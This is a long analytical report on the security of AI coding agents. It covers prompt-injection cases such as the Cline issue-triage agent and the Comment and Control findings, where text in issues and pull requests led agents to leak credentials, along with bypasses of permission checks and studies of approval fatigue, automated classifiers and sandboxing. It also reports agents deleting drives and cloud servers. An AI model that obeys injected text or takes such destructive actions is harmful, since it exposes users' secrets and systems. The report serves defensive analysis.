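The maintainers' choices contributed most. They ran the agent through Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for GitHub Actions. By default, only people with write access to the project can start it, but Cline let everyone do so. An agent that answers strangers' issues more or less requires this, but it doesn't need to run shell commands, edit files or browse the web, all of which Cline allowed. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and a few necessary GitHub operations. He also thinks saving a few minutes doesn't justify using a cache in a release job.

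Some of the weaknesses were defaults. GitHub let jobs that ran on the project's main branch write to a shared cache, even if their workflows never used caching. Nobody had to approve the agent's runs, because GitHub's approval step covers pull requests but not issues. The two marketplaces where Cline publishes its editor extension tie each token to a publisher, so a token meant for nightly releases could also publish normal ones. npm still ran install scripts without requiring confirmation.

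Opening the agent to everyone may not have been purely Cline's choice. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) reports that Anthropic's own sample workflow for sorting issues also opened the agent to everyone. Anthropic's documentation called the option risky and reserved it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", but people who copy a sample may not read the documentation. For them the sample is effectively the default, and RyotaK says many projects inherited the weakness from it. Neither RyotaK nor Khan says that Cline used the sample. Anthropic's own issue-sorting job also gave its agent much narrower tools than Cline's did, allowing one specific shell command and some operations on GitHub issues.

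### A flaw in Anthropic's check

RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security also found that keeping Anthropic's restrictive default wasn't always enough. The check for write access made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue on a public project that hasn't installed it. In one of the action's two modes, a stranger could therefore start the agent without write access. The exception had seemed reasonable because a project's administrators normally install only apps they trust.

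This flaw could have done much more damage than the one at Cline. By default, Claude Code Action had write access to a project's code and workflow files. Anthropic also used a similar workflow in the project where it develops the action, so an attacker could have altered the action and, through it, every project that uses it.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. It finished fixing the sample workflow and related leaks in April. Anthropic stopped publishing a summary of each run by default and made the agent ignore issues edited after the job starts. RyotaK praises the company's response but advises against letting strangers start the agent. By June he had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

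### Comment and Control

Similar weaknesses affected other vendors. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, assisted by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published findings he named Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, they used text in pull requests, issues and comments to make three agents reveal credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

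Copilot was slightly harder to attack because a user had to assign the issue to it, while GitHub started the other two agents automatically. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Comment and Control* that one pull request title hijacked all three agents. SecurityWeek instead describes different text for each agent, which makes the finding a shared pattern rather than a single attack.

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, paid the researchers $100 and removed one tool from the agent. Google paid $1,337 and added cautionary instructions for the model. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan argues that these responses didn't fix the underlying problem, because the agents still read strangers' text in the same environment that holds secrets and powerful tools. He didn't attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

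Guan's criticism is persuasive, particularly for the security reviewer, which mainly needs to read code. Removing one tool at a time has the same weakness as overriding Git's dangerous settings one at a time. Vaughan argues that OpenAI's Codex CLI is better designed because it uses a proxy. But SecurityWeek mentions no test of Codex, so the Comment and Control findings don't show whether the proxy would have helped.

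### Nobody can answer the trust prompt

On a build server, nobody can answer a trust prompt, so a tool in headless mode has to either refuse to use the project's configuration or assume the project is trustworthy. Refusing may break a job that needs the configuration. Assuming trust is reasonable if the maintainers wrote everything in the folder, because whoever set up the job already relied on them. But the folder may contain changes from an outsider's pull request.

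According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), Claude Code Action read its MCP configuration from the pull request's version of the project, so an outsider could run code and steal secrets by opening a malicious pull request. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) lists the medium-severity flaw as fixed in version 1.0.74. The action now replaces the agent's project configuration with the copies from the pull request's target branch before Claude Code starts.

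This works better than refusing or assuming trust. The maintainers have already accepted the replacement files, so the agent can use the project's settings without relying on a stranger's. But the agent still has to read the rest of the pull request, which is the stranger's work.

Codex skips a project's hooks until the user has reviewed them. If this rule also applies in headless mode, an unreviewed hook won't run on a build server. But the review step that Datadog examined didn't cover MCP servers, the kind of configuration involved in the Claude Code Action flaw.

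Google's change to Gemini CLI Action was weaker than either of these. Google added instructions for the model to be careful, but SecurityWeek reports that the model's tools stayed the same. If the model doesn't follow the instructions, it can do as much damage as before.

### GitHub tightens its own defaults

GitHub first changed the token's default access. In 2021, administrators could choose between read-only access and read and write access, with read and write as the default. GitHub (2023) called this "too permissive" and made read-only the default for new organisations, but left existing organisations and projects unchanged.

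Nesbitt (2026) notes that tokens still default to write access in projects created before February 2023. In a later count of Python packages, he found 102,235 projects whose workflow files allowed excessive permissions. He treats this as an upper limit on the projects at risk, because some administrators may have chosen read-only access in their settings. The default changed only for new projects, so older ones depend on administrators who might never look at the setting.

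GitHub next revised the privileged trigger for pull requests. Maintainers sometimes fixed an unsafe workflow on the main branch but left an old copy on another branch, and an outsider could run the old copy by opening a pull request against that branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that, from 8 December 2025, this trigger would always use the workflow on the main branch, so maintainers would no longer need to update every old branch.

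In April 2026, Nesbitt listed the privileged trigger, the write-access default and the shared cache among the features that kept recurring in attacks, and wrote that "as far as I can tell none of them are going away". This soon proved too pessimistic about two of them.

On 18 June, GitHub (2026) changed checkout, the standard component that fetches a project's code for a job. By default, checkout now refuses to fetch an outsider's pull request into a job that has the project's secrets. GitHub extended the change to older supported versions in July, but projects that had pinned checkout to an exact version didn't receive it automatically. Security tools generally recommend pinning, so some careful maintainers had to update by hand. Maintainers who need the old behaviour can turn it back on with an option whose name includes "unsafe". The change doesn't cover code that a job fetches in other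 ways, or jobs that start when someone comments on an issue.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) followed on 26 June. Jobs that outsiders can start can still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This closes the route from Cline's issue-sorting job to its release job, so it would have protected Cline even if the agent had followed a stranger's instructions. A few projects run somewhat slower because their jobs can't save files for later.

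In its strictest change, GitHub Actions will block the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger in all public projects unless a policy explicitly allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). GitHub scheduled the change for 2 December, a month later than first planned, and set two trial periods of two hours each in November so that maintainers could see what would stop working. The block uses a feature introduced in June that lets administrators decide who can start workflows and which events can do so (GitHub, 2026).

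GitHub doesn't mention AI agents in its announcements about checkout, the cache or the blocked trigger. It describes the danger as untrusted code, which was causing harm before agents arrived. The changes only partly help projects that use agents. Cline's agent ran when someone opened an issue, so neither the checkout change nor the December block would have stopped it from starting. An agent can also be misled without running a stranger's code, since reading the issue may be enough.

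### Approving what an agent proposes

GitHub did write some rules specifically for agents. In April 2025, it stopped Copilot's activity from starting workflows automatically (GitHub, 2025). When Copilot proposed a change, someone with write access had to approve the workflows before they ran, as with a pull request from a fork. GitHub deletes runs that go unapproved for 30 days.

Treating Copilot as an outsider makes sense because a stranger's text may have influenced its proposed change. Running the tests would execute that change, possibly with access to secrets. But Copilot needs the test results to find its mistakes, and this rule can delay them for a long time.

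GitHub loosened the rule the following year. Since 13 March 2026, a project's administrators have been able to let workflows run on Copilot's changes without human approval (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub acknowledges the risk in the announcement and keeps approval as the default. Skipping approval is reasonable for a project whose test jobs have no secrets and only a read-only token. The danger is that an administrator turns the option on for convenience and someone later adds a secret to one of those jobs.

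In June, GitHub also began allowing pull requests created by its own Actions bot to run workflows if a person approves, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*. In August, it began holding runs that look suspicious until the project's owners approve them. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* advises owners to refer unclear cases to someone else rather than approve them just to clear the queue.

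A person used to have another chance to catch a bad change before merging it, and GitHub is now automating part of that step. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview feature, off by default, that lets administrators authorise Copilot to approve changes as well as comment on them. If a project turned on this feature and the March option, one agent's change could run its tests and another agent could approve it before any person had read it.

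GitHub also has approval steps for agents that sort issues. A project can have the agent suggest changes for a person to review, or apply the changes it is confident about and hold back the rest. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and make the change directly.

GitHub's more substantial answer is Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents in Actions for jobs such as sorting issues and investigating failed tests. It became generally available in late October 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the agent has read-only access by default, while separate jobs with their own limited permissions make any changes. A misled agent can therefore request a bad change but can't make it directly.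 InfoQ notes that GitHub's protections don't cover custom jobs that teams add or write access that they give the agent directly.

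## Does asking a person for approval still protect anything?

Asking a person for approval still protects something, but much less than the makers of coding agents once hoped. When agents began running commands that nobody had typed, these companies first added permission prompts so that a person could review the commands. Users now approve nearly all of these prompts, and in an experiment, 1,053 testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted for them. Claude Code has replaced most prompts with an automated check, while VS Code offers a similar check but still normally starts with prompts. A person's approval is most useful for a few serious decisions that depend on information only the user has.

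### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most of an agent's commands are harmless and someone who read every one would approve most of them too.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts changing files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look more closely at plans than at single commands. That is plausible, but the rejection rates for plans and single commands measure different things. Users can reject a plan and say what to change, so many of those rejections are probably ordinary editing, while few people want to reword a shell command.

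The clearest sign of fatigue is how many people have stopped the prompts from appearing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approve a program that can run any code, so they allow almost anything.

Many developers say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

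In the same survey, 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent administrator access. If these reports are accurate, the average approval rate understates how carefully people review risky requests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%.

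Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, but they didn't measure how many prompts each person faced, so the result doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. They also point out that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, so the 64% isn't a rate of mistakes.

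Part of the problem is that an approval prompt usually shows a command, and the developer has to work out what it will do. In code review, the developer sees the changed lines. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them and auto-approval in 80. One prompt was for running a project's set-up script, which looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

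### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Approval rates and surveys can't show how often people stop a dangerous command, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic tested how often people stop them by planting a dangerous command in each session.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, on the same commands.

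The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the check stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped 6 that the check had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

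| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands. Adding a person would have raised that only to 89.6%, or 943 commands.

A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses, and the testers rarely did. They stopped about 15% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too, although 6 is a small number to rely on.

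Another 110 commands, more than one in ten, got past both.

### How far to trust the result

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose, and they may have guessed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Owners would probably be more careful. But people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the 13.6% could be too high or too low for ordinary users. To match the check, people would have to do more than six times as well in real work.

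The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic doesn't say how the timing of the planted command was chosen. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, since about five in six people approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

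A larger gap is that the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The closest figure to a false-alarm rate in Anthropic's post comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It had built the check, was deciding whether to make it the default, and sells models that are more useful if they can work for hours without stopping. Anthropic didn't report in the post who chose the planted commands. If they resembled the ones the check was built to catch, the 89% score overstates how well it works. These problems are unlikely to account for the full gap of 75 percentage points, but an outside team should repeat the test with its own commands and count the false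 alarms.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### When people did better

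An independent experiment gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions involving tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. A second relied on a model to review actions. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Compared with the group that set rules, people who judged every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions, and the model blocked 14.5 points more.

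Yan's counts imply that the first group stopped roughly 60% of the excessive actions and the model's review stopped roughly 54%. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, so people did about as well as the model.

Participants had a much easier task than programmers do. They saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third called for a refusal, so they soon got used to saying no. A coding agent's user may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one arrives. Participants had also practised on examples, and anyone could understand the consequences of the actions.

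The third group's results suggest that showing people fewer prompts is not enough. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group. Yan concludes that people wanted to keep deciding case by case, but made worse decisions in the moment than the group that judged everything.

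### Claude Code replaces most prompts with a check

On 14 August 2026, a week after publishing its results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In current versions, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations whose Claude Code is configured for US health-privacy rules. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it, though Claude Code may prompt them once about switching.

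Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, except approvals broad enough to let the agent run any code. It then allows most file reads and most edits inside the project. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges most other actions. By default, it blocks actions such as deploying to production, destroying files that existed before the session, and deleting cloud systems through Terraform, which is how DataTalks.Club lost its servers.

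Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the contents of web pages or command output, so hostile text in those sources can't reach it directly. Google similarly limited the input to the second model in Chrome.

The classifier also considers limits the user states in the conversation. A check like this might have enforced Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a permanent rule for any limit that must hold.

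When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the ordinary approval prompts return. Because a prompt is then rare and means that something unusual is happening, people will probably read it more carefully than if they had already seen dozens that day.

Headless mode has a stricter default. Since version 2.1.302, a run without a chosen mode starts in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless another rule or program allows it. This is safer than assuming approval, as npx does, but a build job may fail until its owner specifies what the agent is allowed to do.

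It is harder to tell how much the check protects against prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves accounted for most of the resistance. Automated checks have failed in other tests, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its own check guarantees safety.

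### Is Autopilot "on by default" in VS Code?

In March 2026, VS Code introduced three permission levels that users could choose for each session, according to GitHub (2026). The default level kept the existing approval prompts, and Bypass Approvals removed them. Autopilot also removed them, answered questions the agent would otherwise have asked the user, and kept the agent working until it judged the task complete. Autopilot is available by default, but ordinary sessions don't start in it.

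On 10 June, Microsoft announced in *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) that Autopilot was "now enabled by default". Techzine reported that the release "enables Autopilot by default for all users". A reader could easily conclude from this that VS Code's agents had stopped asking for permission.

When VS Code's permission levels first appeared, only the preview edition had Autopilot enabled by default, as NT Compatible noted. Version 1.124 extended this to the ordinary edition, but a separate setting decides which level a new chat starts with. According to VS Code's current documentation, that level is Manual permissions unless the user or their organisation has chosen another. The first time users select Autopilot, they see a warning and have to confirm their choice.

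In VS Code's separate window for managing agents, however, sessions that work in a Git worktree, an additional working copy of the project, always run every action without a permission prompt. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that a worktree only keeps code changes separate and doesn't restrict commands, network access or access to other files. A user who picks a worktree for safety therefore gives up the prompts without getting a security barrier.

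VS Code has since renamed the levels, and Autopilot is now a separate mode in the main Copilot harness. VS Code also added a level called Assisted permissions, in which a model checks each action and passes the doubtful ones to the user. When Claude Code blocks an action, it notifies the user, and its agent usually looks for another approach without waiting for an answer. Assisted permissions leaves more decisions to the user but probably produces more prompts.

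Microsoft's treatment of auto-approval has been inconsistent. In September 2025, the VS Code team turned off auto-approval of all tools for everyone who had enabled it, because people had done so without enough thought. Six months later, Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) announced a short chat command that turns the same setting on, and experimental tips that could suggest trying it. Users still get a warning the first time, but they probably won't take approval prompts very seriously if the tool itself suggests skipping them.

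GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets company administrators stop staff from skipping permission prompts in VS Code and Copilot's terminal agent. The setting keeps the prompts on screen but can't ensure that staff read them.

### Limiting what an action can reach

Permission prompts and automated checks depend on a person or program recognising a bad action before it runs, whereas a sandbox's limits apply even to commands that look harmless.

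Sandboxing would help with accidents like the drive deletions on Windows, but VS Code's sandbox is still experimental on Windows and in preview on other systems. It covers commands and the programs they start, while the agent's built-in tools for editing files rely on separate permission checks. The sandbox also doesn't block network access by default, so a command with login credentials could still delete something at a cloud provider.

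Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, argue for isolation as the main protection. They consider step-by-step approval effective if the user checks every command, but say this takes constant attention and removes most of the benefit of using an agent. They expect most developers to "surrender to 'allow all' sooner or later". Their system runs the agent in a container, isolated from the rest of the machine, and treats everything it produces as untrusted. The agent can work there without approval prompts, but they still want a person to review the resulting code.

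Many developers seem willing to give agents more freedom in return for safeguards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy, and 59% of the answers were limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of their actions, or a way to undo those actions.

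Isolation has drawbacks too. An agent that needs a package or a test database may have to leave the sandbox, and someone must then decide whether to allow it. Microsoft advises users to review such requests and not to treat wider access as a routine way to finish a task. If the sandbox is too restrictive for everyday work, these requests will become frequent, and people will probably approve them as quickly as they approved requests before the sandbox.

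### Which approvals are worth keeping?

Prompts still make sense for high-stakes actions. Anthropic recommends that people review changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its experiment found them so poor at spotting danger. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because its planted commands were obviously dangerous and testers didn't need any special knowledge of the system to refuse them. In real incidents, the danger often depended on facts outside the command, which the experiment didn't test. Deleting a storage volume is routine in a staging environment and disastrous in production, and the owner may be the only one who knows which environment the volume is in, or whether a recent backup exists.

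But keeping only the important prompts won't be enough if they look like all the others. Most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, and Yan's rule-setters made worse decisions with fewer prompts. A high-stakes prompt should show what will change, as Prisma 8 does by listing the data a change would delete. The typed confirmation on many cloud providers' websites works similarly.

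GitHub (2026) describes an experimental VS Code feature that can add a risk level and a short safety explanation to the approval prompts for terminal commands. This should help people who don't understand a command. But a model writes the assessment, and a mistaken "low risk" label could make them even less likely to read the command.

Users can also choose which kinds of action need their approval. In Claude Code, they can set a rule that requires a prompt before those actions even in auto mode. Someone who lets the agent edit and test code freely can still insist on approving every change that reaches customers.

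Approving a plan suits people better in one respect, because they can check whether the agent has understood the task. Developers told Wu and colleagues that they stepped in more often because an agent had misunderstood them (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). They also wanted agents to check with them before changing critical code or when instructions were ambiguous. These checks amount to a few questions per task, about things the user knows well.

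Approving a plan doesn't protect against a mistake in carrying it out. The Cursor user who lost the C: drive would probably have approved a plan to move the project and delete the empty folder, because the fault was in the command's quotation marks. People can also approve a bad plan, as Alexey Grigorev did when his agent proposed deleting everything through Terraform.

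## Is an unsafe default a vulnerability or the user's own decision?

Makers of developer tools mostly treat an unsafe default as a vulnerability if the user had no chance to refuse. If a project's code runs before the trust prompt appears, they usually fix the problem, and some publish a CVE, but if it runs after the user has accepted, they usually hold the user responsible. This rule works fairly well when a person opens a project and answers a clear question. It works less well for coding agents, which often choose for themselves what to read and run. Some makers have fixed a default without telling anyone, so people on old versions may not know they need to update.

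### The case for holding users responsible

Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended the editor in January 2026, when people on Hacker News blamed it for the fake recruiters' success. According to Visual Studio Magazine, he said an editor can't offer features such as building a program or running its tests without running some of the project's code. VS Code warns users about this in advance, and anyone who is unsure can stay in Restricted Mode. He wrote that "at a certain point, it's really on the user" not to dismiss such a prominent warning.

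Critics objected that the prompt's warning that VS Code "may automatically execute files" read like boilerplate and omitted what would run. Imms answered that "may" was accurate because the editor doesn't know what the user's extensions will do with a project. His team had considered including more technical detail but decided it was probably too much.

In *Raising the bar*, a May 2026 post about its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), GitHub makes users responsible for judging which of the site's 600 million repositories to trust. It calls cloning "an act of trust". If an attack works only because the user sought out hostile content, or gave it to an AI tool, GitHub generally doesn't count it as a bypass of its security.

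GitHub applied this reasoning in October 2026, after the security company Adversa AI reported that Copilot's terminal agent could leak a developer's secrets when it read a web page in autopilot mode. GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It told The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content, according to *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026).

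GitHub has a practical reason for a strict rule. AI tools have made vulnerability reports easier to produce, many reports include no evidence of real harm, and some companies have closed their bounty programmes.

### Code that ran before anyone agreed

Cursor used a similar argument in July 2026, but it was much less convincing in that case. Cursor's terminal agent can work in a worktree, where by default it ran a setup step that a project file could define. Manifold Security found that this step ran before the trust prompt and reported it on 20 July. On 23 July, Cursor released a build in which the step waited for the user's answer. On 29 July, it closed Manifold's report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact.

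Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* gives Cursor's two reasons: an attacker needed the user to clone or open a hostile project, and Manifold hadn't demonstrated a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold replied that cloning projects is what the product is for. It added that CVE-2025-64109, a serious flaw Cursor had fixed the year before, depended on the same first step.

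Cursor's second reason is hard to defend because the user hadn't yet made a decision that the code could bypass. Cursor's own fix was to make the code wait until the user decided.

The first reason also conflicts with the usual way of scoring flaws, which lowers a flaw's score if the victim has to do something but doesn't disqualify it. According to OpenCVE, one of the Git flaws in Codex requires user interaction and still scores 7.3 out of 10. Zero Day Initiative calls another Codex flaw a vulnerability even though the victim must open a malicious folder.

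Cursor had already been in a longer dispute with the security company Mindgard. On Windows, opening a project in Cursor's editor could run a program from the project's folder instead of the real Git. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* dates Mindgard's first report to 15 December 2025, and Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes seven months of attempts to reach Cursor after that. The report was at first closed as "Informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne, the service that handles Cursor's bounty reports, reopened it and reproduced the flaw.

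In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor admits that it didn't reply to the researcher promptly, but maintains that the report was out of scope. It describes a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which projects, outside content and tools to bring in, and Cursor provides controls to help them. The main control for unfamiliar projects is Workspace Trust, which Cursor leaves off by default. Users with the default settings were therefore never asked whether they trusted a project, although Cursor's argument depends on them making that decision.

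### How makers labelled similar reports

The GitSpawn findings allow a comparison because Manifold reported similar Git flaws to several makers within a month. The table also includes Cursor's two other cases.

| Agent and report | Maker's response | Public notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Git flaws | Fixed | Three CVEs |
| goose, GitSpawn | Acknowledged and fixed | CVE and advisory |
| Hermes Agent, GitSpawn | No assessment after six contacts; fixed later in the source code | CVE |
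| Claude Code, two GitSpawn reports | Closed both as duplicates; fixed one, and probably the other since | No changelog entry found |
| Cursor, GitSpawn | Closed as a duplicate; fixed | No advisory found |
| Cursor, worktree setup | Closed as informative; fixed | No advisory or changelog entry |
| Cursor, Mindgard's report | Called out of scope; fixed | Forum statement |
| Qwen Code, GitSpawn | Accepted; unpatched on 1 September | None reported |
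| Grok Build, GitSpawn | Closed as a duplicate; unpatched on 1 September | None reported |

OpenAI's part is the easiest to confirm because the company assigned the CVEs itself. Cursor confirmed the Mindgard fix on its own forum, and The Hacker News quotes goose's advisory that the code ran with "no tool approval, no trust prompt". Most of the other GitSpawn responses come from Manifold's account, which paddo summarises. paddo also searched for advisories and changelog entries, but a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a published record.

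Closing a report as a "duplicate" means that someone reported the flaw earlier. This often isn't a dismissal, because the maker may already be working on the flaw. Anthropic matched one of Manifold's two reports to a different report from the same day, and the second to an internal ticket. But xAI, which makes Grok Build, closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of one that it had already closed as informative, which amounts to a rejection.

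OpenAI has rejected reports of this kind too. Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a February 2026 report that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI keep trusting a folder in later sessions once a user has approved it. Anthropic labelled the report informative, OpenAI informational, and Google "Won't Fix". Antunovic thinks the behavior is a vulnerability but concedes that the tools work as designed. OpenAI's response is compatible with its position on CVE-2026-19593, since in that record it points out that the code ran without a trust prompt or an approval.

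GitHub makes a similar distinction in its bounty rules for Copilot. Its reasoning is that "Copilot proposes; you decide", so it pays nothing for a report that shows only that hostile text influenced the model. But a report may qualify if Copilot acts without a confirmation that the step normally requires.

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Github/Copilot package* lists a vulnerability in which a repository nested inside a project could run code when Copilot's terminal agent used Git. This seems somewhat inconsistent with *Raising the bar*, where GitHub says that code run by Git hooks in a project the user checked out is "how Git works by design". The cases may differ because the agent, not the user, ran Git in the first one.

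### What users lose when a fix is silent

A CVE can reach people who never read a software maker's announcements. OpenAI's record for the 7.3-rated flaw lists the affected versions of Codex, the versions with the fix, and a precaution for anyone who can't update yet. A company can check its staff's computers for the affected versions.

Users of Cursor's terminal agent got nothing comparable for the worktree flaw. People who update automatically were probably safe within days, but a company that kept its staff on an older build had no particular reason to update, at least until Manifold published its findings on 10 August. Manifold made this point too, and noted that Cursor had published advisories for the same kind of flaw twice before. One was presumably for CVE-2025-64109. Intruder, which tracks CVEs, also lists a critical flaw involving Git that Cursor fixed in version 2.5.

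Staying silent about a flaw can also hurt the tool's maker. In Cursor's forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a customer asked for an official notice about the Mindgard flaw. The customer's security team had stopped using Cursor because news coverage made the flaw sound unresolved. Cursor replied that its editor no longer looks for programs in the opened folder on Windows, and updated its earlier statement to make clear that it had fixed the flaw.

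Users can miss a published CVE. paddo found none of OpenAI's three CVEs in the Codex project's own security advisories, where some users would look first.

Much of this dispute comes from treating three company decisions as one: whether to pay the researcher, whether to change the product and whether to tell users. GitHub has good reasons to be strict about payment, and now sends researchers branded merchandise when a minor report leads to a fix. But a company can refuse to pay and still publish an advisory. If a report led it to change the product, it has little reason to keep the change from its users.

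### Does trusting a folder cover everything in it?

VS Code's earlier separate warnings confused people, which supports Imms's view that one answer should cover a whole folder. He is also right that the editor can't list everything that might run.

The makers of coding agents have less excuse, at least for the agent's own settings, because they know which files their product reads. Gemini CLI reportedly shows users what is about to run and lets them refuse individual MCP servers, and Codex already has a separate review of hooks.

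GitHub's claim that cloning is an act of trust goes too far. GitHub tells users to review code before running it, and many people do that in an editor after cloning. Restricted Mode is meant for this kind of review. Imms himself keeps unfamiliar projects in a separate folder and decides whether to trust each one when he opens it, so he evidently doesn't think having a copy of a project means trusting it.

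A reasonable middle position is that trusting a folder covers what a user would expect a project to do, such as run a build or tests when asked. It less clearly covers a program that starts before the user has asked for anything, particularly if the trust prompt didn't mention it.

### Does a person's consent cover what an agent does?

GitHub's reply about Copilot's terminal agent is partly fair. In Adversa's test, the user chose both the web page and a mode in which the agent doesn't stop to ask. But a user who asks an agent to read a page hasn't asked it to follow instructions on that page. People read untrustworthy web pages every day with little risk to the files on their computers, and a user could easily expect the same of an agent.

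The user also didn't control the most important factor, which model was running, so two people could make the same decision and get opposite results. Heaton reports that one model followed the page's instructions in half of Adversa's attempts, while two others refused. According to Adversa, users of Copilot's automatic model selection neither pick the model nor find out which one is running.

In ordinary use, a coding agent often chooses which web pages to read. A programmer who asks for a bug fix hasn't chosen the forum post that the agent finds while looking for a solution. *Raising the bar* assumes that "the user chose to provide that input", which is more often true of a chat assistant than of a coding agent.

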